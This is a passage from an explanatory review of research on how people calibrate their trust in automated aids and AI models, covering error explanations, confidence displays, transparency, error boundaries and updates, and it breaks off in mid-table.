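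Practice with failures is not enough if people can't tell what the failures have in common. In the rerouting experiment, both groups practised with one unreliable scenario and one reliable one. But to make the pattern harder to work out, the researchers told the untrained group that these scenarios used a third algorithm, a blend of the other two. That group's poor discrimination is therefore weak evidence of what well-designed practice could do. Woroch and Zingale (2019) followed up in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* with an experiment on how different training methods affect the usefulness of such tools.

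Concentrated practice can also mislead an operator who doesn't know what to look for. If half the training scenes are cluttered, the detector will be right in 80% of them overall. An operator who remembers only that figure will make the wrong choice every time when she returns to the grassland, trusting herself in the open and the detector in clutter, and would have been better off with no training. Telling her before she starts that trees affect the detector's accuracy, and sorting the feedback by terrain, should make this mistake less likely.

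## Explaining why the aid makes errors

A briefing can also explain why the detector makes errors. If the operator knows that trees reflect radar strongly, she may find an error among trees easier to forgive and may also anticipate the next one. There is good evidence that explanations make people more forgiving of errors, but much less evidence that they help people anticipate them.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for camouflaged soldiers in slides of Fort Sill with the help of an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust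 was unwarranted.

The number of errors alone does not explain the distrust. In the earlier soldier-spotting work, students expected a computer to make about 14 mistakes on 200 slides. An aid that is right 90% of the time would make about 20, only slightly worse. Someone who kept a careful tally would have little reason to turn against such an aid, so users must be giving its errors extra weight.

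### Why an explanation restores trust

One account of what happens has six steps:

1. People expect an automated aid to be almost perfect.
2. An error contradicts this expectation, so they notice it and remember it.
3. If the right answer was obvious to them, they take the error as proof that the aid is incompetent, and doubt its other answers too.
4. When they learn of a cause, they see that a competent aid could have made the same error.
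5. They therefore hold the error against the aid less, and their trust recovers.
6. Nothing in steps 4 and 5 depends on how often the aid is wrong, so trust recovers for poor aids as well as good ones.

The first three steps come from a 2001 argument by Pomranky, Dzindolet and Peterson, which *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) sets out in detail. Madhavan found that errors on easy trials damage trust the most, which supports the third step. The other steps are an interpretation of the 2003 results. Those results also fit a simpler idea, that people trust a machine more when they know anything about how it works. To distinguish the two, researchers could give some students technical facts about the aid that are unrelated to its errors. If trust rose just as much, then the explanation does not raise trust by excusing the errors.

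Forgiving an error after hearing its cause can be reasonable. Suppose the operator is 95% sure that her detector works properly. She thinks a working detector errs once in 100 scenes and a broken one errs half the time. After a single error, she should put the chance that it is broken at 72%. If she then learns that trees can fool a working detector, and raises her estimate of a working detector's error rate to one in ten, that chance should fall to 21%.

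But she had to supply the "one in ten" herself. She can know that trees cause the detector to make errors without knowing whether they do so in 5% of scenes or 40%. If the true figure is 40%, she has excused errors that should have made her doubt the detector.

Excusing errors also raises the apparent reliability of a bad aid more than that of a good one, because the bad aid has more errors to excuse. Suppose one aid is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and a user disregards half of each aid's errors because she knows what caused them. Out of 100 answers from each, she counts 90 correct and 5 wrong for the better aid, so it looks about 95% reliable. She counts 60 correct and 20 wrong for the worse aid, so it looks 75% reliable. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to about 20, and the worse aid may now look good enough to use.

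### Explanations that excuse and explanations that predict

An explanation excuses errors if it gives the user a reason to expect some. It predicts errors if it also lets her tell, before she relies on an answer, that this answer is more likely than usual to be wrong. Here is an excusing explanation for the example detector:

"The detector looks for areas that stand out from their background. Some natural objects stand out as much as vehicles do, so it will sometimes make mistakes."

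And here is a predicting explanation for the same detector:

"The detector looks for areas that stand out from their background. Trees send back strong radar signals and cast radar shadows, so the detector is right in only 65% of scenes with trees, compared with 95% on open ground."

Both explanations are true and describe the same weakness. With the one that excuses the detector's errors, the operator can keep using the detector when she might otherwise have given up on it. But she still doesn't know which natural objects cause trouble or how often, so she can't treat one scene differently from another. With the one that predicts the errors, she can use the detector's answers in the open and her own among trees.

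Switching in this way is her best policy both on the grassland and in the woodland. Suppose instead that she hears the excusing explanation when she has seen a few errors and is about to stop using the detector. If it persuades her to accept every answer, her accuracy will rise by 6 percentage points on the grassland but fall by 6 in the woodland. The explanation has the same effect on her trust in both places, but it omits the information she needs to tell whether that effect will help her. This is probably what went wrong when students in the 2003 studies trusted an aid more than it deserved. Even a student who knew exactly what caused the aid's errors might not have had time to look for it if the slides passed as quickly as in the earlier Fort Sill experiment.

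A briefing that only names the condition would also let her switch by terrain. Knowing the cause helps when she meets something the briefing didn't cover. Metal fences also reflect radar strongly, so an operator who understands the problem with trees might be wary near a fence even if nobody has tested the detector there. She would still have to guess how much worse the detector works near a fence, and it might work just as well.

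She can also check a predicting explanation against what happens. If the detector erred as often in the open as among trees, she would know within a few dozen scenes of each kind that the explanation was wrong or out of date. She could not discover that the excusing explanation was a poor guide, because it is compatible with any number of errors in any kind of scene.

### Showing people the aid's method

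Designers can describe an aid's method and leave users to work out its weaknesses. In Oduor's experiment, people added hospitals, housing and businesses to a simulated city called Policity, trying to keep its population as healthy as possible. An automated aid with either high or low reliability made suggestions. Some participants could see the aid's algorithm, as either text or a diagram.

Showing the algorithm in either format affected how much people said they trusted the aid. Their trust also depended on how reliable they thought the aid was. Oduor reports that both had a direct effect on performance.

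Oduor had hoped that people who understood the algorithm would predict the aid's behaviour and judge whether it was acting appropriately. A change in trust is weak evidence of that, because trust can change without people getting better at picking out bad suggestions. A more direct test would be to ask participants, before they saw the results, to mark the suggestions they expected to be bad.

How much someone can predict from a description of an algorithm probably depends on what else they know. A radar specialist who read how the aid in See and colleagues' study picked out its regions of interest could work out that trees would be a problem. A novice would learn only that the aid's method sounds sensible, so the same description would give her a reason to excuse its errors without helping her predict them.

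The theory of trust that Oduor uses gives a reason to expect this. Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it exists). A description of the aid's algorithm is information about process. Someone who trusts an aid because its method makes sense can keep trusting it even when it performs poorly.

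### Raw data beside a snow forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) came close to comparing information that could reveal an aid's errors with information that could not. Students decided whether to close a school, which was supposed to close if 6 inches or more of snow fell. A fictional forecaster predicted the snowfall, and following its predictions led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After each decision, students saw how much snow had fallen.

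Each student saw ten forecasts with raw data and ten without. The raw data were coloured icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing the wind direction and the positions of the storm and the school. In the first experiment, with 208 participants, forecast errors represented the difficulty of predicting the weather. The raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, with 163 participants, errors represented miscalculations by the forecaster. The raw data agreed with the snow that actually fell, so a student who could read them would notice when the forecast didn't match.

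| Effect of adding raw data | Experiment 1: data matched the forecast | Experiment 2: data matched the snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end of ten forecasts | No significant change | Higher, mainly with the 70% forecaster |
| Following the forecast | No significant change | Less often, mainly with the 70% forecaster |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No significant change |

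In both experiments, seeing raw data raised students' trust before each decision by roughly half a point on a six-point scale. More than half the students also thought the forecasts with raw data were more accurate (55% in the first experiment and 63% in the second), although forecasts with and without it were equally accurate. This looks like the effect of an excusing explanation, especially in the first experiment, where the data supported wrong forecasts as strongly as right ones.

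In the second experiment, students went against the 70% forecaster more often when they had raw data, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The data could have exposed the forecaster's errors, but the students probably couldn't interpret it. They needed to count how many of the four pieces of information pointed to heavy snow. Three or four meant at least 6 inches, and one or two meant 6 inches or less. Nobody told the students this, and several said they found the data confusing.

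The drop in correct decisions in the first experiment may come from the forecasts rather than the raw data. The forecasts shown with raw data differed from those shown without it, and Short found that students were less likely to follow forecasts close to 6 inches. A student could have ignored the data and followed most forecasts, but always kept the school open when the forecast was exactly 6 inches. With the 90% forecaster, that student would have been right nine times out of ten without raw data and seven times out of ten with it. With the 70% forecaster, the scores would have been eight without it and seven with it.

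If the second experiment used the same forecasts, as its description suggests, the raw data may have helped somewhat there. Students were about as accurate with the data as without it, even though the forecasts were harder for anyone who was wary of the 6-inch mark.

Comparing the experiments directly should avoid that problem, but the results are mostly inconclusive. Short predicted that students in the second experiment would trust the forecasts with raw data more, follow them less and make better decisions. The experiments did not differ significantly in trust before or after each decision, in how often students followed the forecast, or in accuracy, although the difference in accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.07). Trust at the end was unexpectedly and significantly lower in the second experiment, and the drop seemed to be in the forecasts without raw data. Those forecasts should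 have looked the same to students in both experiments, so the difference may come from who took part.

The experiments also don't show how people react to different causes of error. Students saw wrong forecasts, but the instructions apparently didn't say whether the errors came from bad luck or miscalculation, and someone without the raw data could not have known. Researchers would have to tell people the cause to find out whether they forgive an error caused by unpredictable weather more readily than a miscalculation.

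Another of Short's results resembles the distrust of reliable aids in the 2003 studies. Students with the 70% forecaster remembered its error rate as 32% on average in both experiments, close to the true 30%. Those with the 90% forecaster remembered its 10% error rate as 16% in one experiment and 18% in the other. Rare errors may have been especially memorable. However, people who misremember a figure as low as 10% have much more room to guess too high than too low, which would also raise the average.

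Short also concludes that students followed the 70% forecaster too much, because they followed it more than 80% of the time. That conclusion is doubtful for the first experiment, where students could not tell from the data when a forecast was wrong. A student who followed a random 70% of forecasts would have made the right decision only 58% of the time.

### Warning people about an AI model's weakness

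Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people are better at judging an AI model when they know about one of its technical weaknesses. A representative UK sample of 418 participants saw an AI model's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how dependable the assessment was, along with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most. They rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

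Five groups received different introductions to the AI. The first saw no example assessments, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. The warning about distorted photographs was the only part of the introduction that reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. A general questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no effect once the analysis accounted for differences between people, such as how readily they trust AI in general. Even for individual cases, the effect was inconsistent. Compared with seeing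 no examples, the warning made a significant difference to trust on three of six measures of the AI's performance, and to estimated accuracy on four.

Which 15 lesions people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, compared with about 3% for the introduction. This effect could arise even if participants didn't notice how good the AI's assessments were, although Ventura and colleagues take it as a sign that they did. For example, a person who rates every assessment at 70 out of 100 is perfectly calibrated if the AI is right in 70% of her cases, and 20 points out if it is right in 50%. The choice of lesions explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

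They also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants got no feedback on which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from. The researchers compared ratings with the AI's performance over a whole set of lesions, so even well-calibrated participants might not have trusted the right assessments more than the wrong ones. The operator who trusts her detector 89% in every scene would have scored well by this measure.

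The warning described a cause of the AI's errors but gave participants no easy way to spot them. A participant looking at a single photograph could not tell whether a small rotation would have changed the AI's answer. But someone using a similar app at home could photograph the same mole twice in slightly different light and distrust the result if the score jumped.

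## Showing reliability at the moment of use

A briefing about trees helps only if the operator remembers it and notices the trees. The detector's display can make her less reliant on memory and attention by adding information to each answer. It could show a confidence value for the current scene, such as "62% sure", or a warning that the detector is less reliable in the current conditions. It could also show the raw data or reasoning behind the answer, for example by outlining the patches of the radar image that exceeded the detector's threshold.

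| Live information | What the operator no longer has to learn | What the aid must know about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence value | Which conditions matter, and how reliable the aid is in each | How likely this particular answer is to be right |
| Warning about the condition | Which conditions matter, and how to recognise them | Whether the condition is present, and that it lowers accuracy |
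| Raw data or reasoning | How reliable the aid is, provided she can check the answer herself | Only what it used to reach the answer |

A good confidence value is harder to produce than a warning about trees, but it can improve accuracy more. Suppose the detector is right in 80% of one half of the cluttered scenes and 50% of the other half, and its display correctly shows which half each scene belongs to. If the operator is right in 75% of both halves, she can accept the detector's answers in the first half and use her own in the second. She will then be right in 77.5% of cluttered scenes, compared with 75% if she had only the warning and relied on herself in all of them. In the woodland, this raises her overall accuracy from 79% to 81%.

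### Two experiments on confidence displays

McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on their aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Spain (2009) gives as 70% in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*. The others had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, with levels corresponding to 89%, 50% and 25%.

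Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found no overall benefit from showing users the automation's confidence. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The best choice depended on the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, on how much each mattered for the mission, and on hazards along the route. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each proposal labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that proposals with these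 labels were right 90% and 60% of the time, which matched their real accuracy.

Every student used a basic display for half the missions and, for the other half, a more detailed one that showed the Recommender's reasoning.

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Right overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 83% |
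| Detailed, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 86–87% |
| Detailed, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 86–87% |

Students paid attention to the labels. They accepted 91% of the Recommender's good advice when it was labelled highly confident and 87% when it was labelled somewhat confident. But they also rejected only 64% of its bad advice when it was labelled highly confident, compared with 74% when it was labelled somewhat confident. They took longer over recommendations labelled less confident.

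### Why the results differ

Low confidence meant something different in the two experiments. When the icing aid's confidence was low, its advice was right only 25% of the time. If the pilots were choosing between two responses, they could be right 75% of the time by doing the opposite. In the other experiment, low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so it was still worth accepting for someone who had nothing better to go on.

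Suppose high and low confidence are equally common, and a user has no judgement of her own. If high-confidence advice is right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice 25%, she can accept the first and reverse the second, and be right 82% of the time. Without the labels she would accept everything and be right 57% of the time. If the figures are instead 90% and 60%, she should accept everything, so she will be right 75% of the time whether or not she sees the labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to the same difference between the two kinds of label, and note that some pilots reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice. That policy served them well on average, but it made them reject low-confidence advice even when it was right.

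Without the Recommender, the students chose correctly in about 83% of practice missions. If they had accepted every highly confident recommendation and worked out the other missions themselves, they would have been right about 86.5% of the time. With the basic display and confidence labels, they were right 83% of the time. The labels could therefore have improved accuracy by only a few percentage points, and students gained less than half of that.

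Pilots also had to fly the aircraft, while students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft observe that people had a second task in earlier studies where graded warnings helped, and they suggest that people depend more on confidence when they have little time to check advice. Spain describes one of the earliest such experiments, in which Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that alarms that showed the likelihood of a problem helped people who were also doing a tracking task. This fits the rerouting experiment, where knowing the Recommender-like tool's weakness helped only under high workload. However, the difference between 25% and 60% is enough to explain much of the contrast, because it would matter even if pilots and students had behaved the same way.

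### Misreading a low number

Spain tested confidence values in a task much like the example operator's. His 115 participants, nine of whom he later excluded, looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images that appeared for one second each. Some worked alone. The others saw a message after most images saying that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. These values were accurate, so a target was present in, for example, 75% of the images given a confidence of 75%.

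When the aid showed 25% confidence that a target was present, there was a 75% chance that there was no target, so a value of 25% was as useful as one of 75%. But participants trusted the aid least when it showed 25% (2.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.1 at 75%), and many said they thought it was wrong at the lower values. They seem to have taken a low value to mean that the aid was poor, rather than that a target was probably absent.

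| Stated chance of a target | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people reported a target | 36% | 54% | 75% |
| False alarms, as a share of empty scenes | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| Right overall (calculated) | 57% | 56% | 68% |
| Right if they had followed the number | 75% | 50% | 75% |

A user who follows the display reports a target when it shows a 75% chance of one and no target when it shows a 25% chance. People instead reported targets at a rate close to the displayed probability. Some of Wiegmann's participants made a similar mistake with an aid's overall reliability.

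Spain also added two levels of visual noise to the images. In the noisier images, people could hardly tell whether a target was present, so they had little reason to overrule the display. They could see more in the clearer images, but not enough to do much better than the number alone.

He reports that the aid did not improve people's sensitivity, their ability to tell scenes with targets from scenes without them. This understates what the display offered, because the sensitivity score appears to average values he calculated separately for each confidence level. Every image within a level came with the same number, so the number could not help people tell those images apart. It was useful for showing which group of images was more likely to contain targets.

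The aid's description also affected how participants responded. Spain told some people that it was an expert system and others that it was a novice one, although it performed identically for both groups. Those told it was an expert system reported more targets (58% versus 52%) and raised more false alarms (51% versus 45%).

He suggests changing the message from "25% confident that a target could be present" to "75% confident that a target is not present". People would then not have to invert the number themselves, and the change would be simple to test. There has been little research on how to word confidence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found no direct comparisons between confidence in words and confidence in numbers.

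### Showing how the aid reached its answer

The detailed display in the vehicle experiment helped more than the confidence labels. It showed how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which hazards the score included. The storm's symbol was missing from the graph if the Recommender had left the storm out, and the graph contained the wrong figure if the Recommender had miscalculated the storm's effect. Students could therefore check the advice without knowing how often it was right.

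Students improved almost entirely by accepting more good advice rather than by catching more bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also found that with the detailed display, students made correct decisions about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender slightly more.

One possible reason is that the detailed display gave each vehicle's figures already adjusted for the hazards, whereas students using the basic display had to make the adjustments themselves. A student who used the adjusted figures without checking them would agree with good advice more often but be no better at catching errors.

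*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating the reasoning from the arithmetic. In this study, 193 people did a similar task with 120 missions. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half of them and 90% reliable for the rest. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for the vehicles, but only the more transparent one showed how it had calculated them.

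The more transparent display made people faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. It also eliminated the extra disuse that came with the 65% aid, but did not reduce the extra misuse that came with the 90% aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a highly reliable aid less, so they may not look closely enough at its reasoning to find the rare mistake.

This limit is serious when reliability depends on conditions. If the detector is right in 95% of open scenes, an operator may have stopped checking its evidence by the time she drives in among the trees. The experiment didn't test a change in reliability, because each person worked with only one level.

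Its measure of accuracy was also unusually strict. To get credit for accepting good advice, people had to choose the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The more transparent display made that second judgement much easier. So some of the reduction in disuse may have come from people spotting harmless errors in the information rather than accepting more good advice.

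### Transparency across many studies

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined results from many experiments. Short gives their effect sizes, which are probably in standard deviations:

| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
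| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but less than half as much when it failed. It also increased dependence most when the automation failed, which is when users should depend on it less. This is odd, because depending more on a failing aid would normally cause more errors, not fewer. The averages for errors and dependence may come from different sets of experiments.

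In a less favourable meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That doesn't show that transparency has no effect, particularly with so few studies. The average may also be less informative than it seems, because Sargent and colleagues count explanations, confidence ratings and raw data as transparency, and the vehicle experiment shows that one of these can help where another does not. Raw data can also fail for a reason unrelated to the aid, as when Short's students could not interpret the weather icons.

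### Showing that the condition is a poor one

Few experiments test a display of the conditions that make an aid unreliable. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants replanned routes for surveillance and reconnaissance vehicles. They worked either by hand, with an aid that was right 80% of the time, or with the same aid plus a display of what affected its reliability. When the aid was right, people covered more of what they needed to observe than they did by hand. Their performance suffered when the aid was wrong, but the display made up for some of the loss.

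This is encouraging, because people gained from the display even though it left them to decide what the conditions implied. In the Mars experiment, too, people who saw the weather were better at rejecting the computer's bad advice. But 17 people is a small sample, and a display that shows conditions may also help people plan a better route by themselves. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same information to people working without the aid.

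### When the display is confidently wrong

All these experiments gave people truthful information about the aid. The main objection to confidence displays is that they may fail when users need them most. An aid's confidence estimate is based on familiar conditions, so in unfamiliar ones the estimate can be as wrong as the aid's answer.

Suppose the designers based the detector's confidence values on scenes of open ground and woodland. The army then sends it to a rocky desert, where it is right half the time but still reports 90% confidence. The operator is right 75% of the time there, so she should rely on herself. If she gives the display as much weight as 20 scenes of her own experience, she will need about 12 desert scenes, with feedback, before her estimate of the detector falls to 75%. A long record of accurate values would slow this correction. If months of them have led her to give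 the display the weight of 100 scenes, she will need about 60 desert scenes.

A warning about vegetation would not appear in the desert, and the operator might find its absence reassuring. Raw data could still help, because she can see the rocks even if the detector has no category for them. But the vehicle experiments give little reason to expect her to check carefully enough.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people use misleading confidence values. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

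| AI's average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people adopted its advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Improvement in their accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost almost half the benefit of its help. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that it was overconfident. These low rates are unsurprising, because by the statistical standards used earlier, a user would need to check roughly 140 answers to tell that an AI with a stated accuracy of 80% was really 70% accurate.

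In the second experiment, another 126 people learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and got feedback on each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but their final results did not significantly improve. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice. Their trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were just as accurate. Many seem to have concluded that the AI itself was poor, when they could have subtracted 10 points from each confidence value.

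Li and colleagues count an AI as well calibrated if its average confidence equals its average accuracy. A display that showed "89% sure" for every scene on the grassland would meet that standard but wouldn't help users tell the detector's good conditions from its bad ones. Designers need to compare confidence with accuracy separately in each condition, which they can do only for conditions they have thought to test.

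### Displays that people stop noticing

Even accurate reliability information has no effect if users don't look at it. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes an earlier experiment from *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), in which people kept relying too much on an AI even though a reliability indicator was always on screen. An additional signal, which appeared when their behaviour suggested too much trust, corrected this over-reliance. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constant monitoring can also add to people's workload.

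Fukuchi and Yamada's method tries to show a confidence value only when it is likely to change someone's mind for the better. It predicts how likely the person is to give the present task to the AI, both with the value on screen and without it. It then compares these predictions with the AI's chance of success:

benefit of showing confidence = |r_without − p| − |r_with − p|

Here p is the AI's chance of success, and r_without and r_with are the predicted chances that the person relies on the AI without and with seeing its confidence value. The method shows the value if doing so would narrow the gap between the person's reliance and p by more than a threshold. For example, suppose the AI has a 20% chance of success. If the person would rely on it 70% of the time without seeing its confidence and 30% of the time after seeing it, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, so the value is worth showing.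 If the person already relies on it only 25% of the time, the gap is just 5 points and there is little to gain.

In their test, people saw 60 images of distorted letters and digits and chose whether to read each one themselves or leave it to an AI. The AI had been trained on only two of the four styles of image and was much less accurate on the others, so its reliability depended on a condition that people could see. When the confidence values appeared at random, showing fewer of them made people's choices worse, but it made little difference when the method chose when to show them.

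This suggests that people can learn something about the AI and need reminding only in some cases. However, the two sets of results came from separate groups recruited at different stages, 151 people with random values and 52 with selected ones. The method also needs a record of people's choices before it can predict them, which is easy to get when they click a button but harder when an operator silently ignores a mark on a screen.

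Letting users decide when to see more information is simpler but may not help, because an operator who is unaware of a problem has no particular reason to ask for more detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of transparency used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed level.

Selective prompts also depend on the aid's estimate of its own accuracy. In the rocky desert, the method would put the detector's chance of success at 90%, so it would not discourage the operator from relying on the detector. If she had become suspicious and started using her own judgement, the method might even prompt her to trust the detector again.

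## AI models whose failure conditions users cannot see

An operator whose automation is less reliable in rocky desert can see the rocks, but someone who asks a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) about a contract may see nothing unusual in a question that the model will get wrong. For example, the model might make mistakes when the answer depends on two clauses many pages apart. To recognize such a question, the user would have to find both clauses herself, which would leave her little need for the model.

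Users may also lack a name for the condition that affects a model's reliability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's performance can depend on prompt format, text length and tokenization, which is how software cuts text into pieces for the model to process. Few users would think to look for a link between tokenization and the model's errors.

A general-purpose model also does many kinds of work. The detector's operator needs about 24 checked scenes of each kind to tell 95% reliability from 65%. At that rate, a user who gives a model 30 kinds of work would have to check about 720 answers, and the developer might replace the model before she finished.

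*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats users' inability to see when an AI will fail as an economic problem of missing information. In Gans's theory, an AI has correct answers to scattered questions and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. He compares it to a bridge whose planks sag between supports. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the 8-metre spans, so the average span under her is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports would halve every span, though she would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones.

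The average is 5 or 6.8 metres, depending on how the tester calculates it. A benchmark that sampled questions in the proportions users ask them would give the larger figure. The walker still could not know from that figure which span she is on, and Gans shows that learning this from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

### The error boundary

The error boundary is the line between the cases an AI model gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function. For an input x and the model's answer h(x):

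f(x, h(x)) = true if the answer is right, and false if it is wrong

A user's mental model of when the AI fails is a guess. She has to base it on the features she can see, which may not be the ones the AI uses.

Suppose an AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, but errs for old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure. To know when to overrule it, a doctor must remember both combinations of age and blood pressure. Bansal and colleagues call the boundary between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong more parsimonious when it is simpler to describe, so this boundary would be more parsimonious if the AI erred for only one of those combinations.

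They call a boundary stochastic if the description doesn't perfectly separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, for example if the AI is still right for 10% of the young patients with low blood pressure. This can happen when two patients look the same to the doctor but differ in something that only the AI has data on.

To test how these properties affect learning, Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. The workers could not judge the objects on their own, but an AI called Marvin gave advice. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

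Workers generally got closer to the best possible choices as they gained experience. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

Workers scored lower when the boundary had two combinations of features than when it had one, and their scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. This may be because more boundaries were possible. If each object has three features with two values each, there are 12 possible two-feature combinations, such as "small and circular", and up to 66 pairs of them. With ten features, there are 180 such combinations. For a given number of features, however, workers scored better when a single combination included more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute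 to the errors being more specific.

Stochastic boundaries were harder to learn, especially when Marvin could err on either side.

| Marvin's error rate where the rule applied | Error rate elsewhere | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

The example detector has a boundary of this last kind, since it errs in 35% of cluttered scenes and 5% of open ones. However, workers in the last condition also had little reason to learn the boundary. Where the rule didn't apply, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions, so someone who gave up and always pressed the button lost very little.

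The experiments probably make learning look easier than it is. Each condition had 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed. Workers could also see and name every feature that mattered, whereas the contract reader would first have to think of "distance between clauses" as a feature.

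### Updates that move the boundary

Bansal and colleagues also describe separate work from the same year, in which they found that an update can make an AI more accurate but its user less accurate, if the new version makes mistakes where the old one was right. They measure an update's "backward compatibility" as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

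Suppose the contract model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and all 20 errors are about payment dates. The user has learned this and looks up payment dates herself, so she ends up with 100 correct answers. A new version gets 90 right, including all the payment dates, but makes 10 errors on other subjects. If she still checks only payment dates, she ends up with 90 correct answers, 10 fewer than before, even though the model gets 10 more right. The new version gets 70 of the 80 questions the old one answered correctly, so the update's backward compatibility is 87.5%.

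Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions of an AI to avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it. A developer could also tell users what has changed, but only if it knows where the new errors are.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of generalising the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks ranging from law to tracking the positions of football players. People estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

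For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change them. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. The score for each question was:

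y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A weight of 99 represents a user who relies on the model only when she is at least 99% sure it is right. The researchers scaled the total so that a perfect score was 1.

| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
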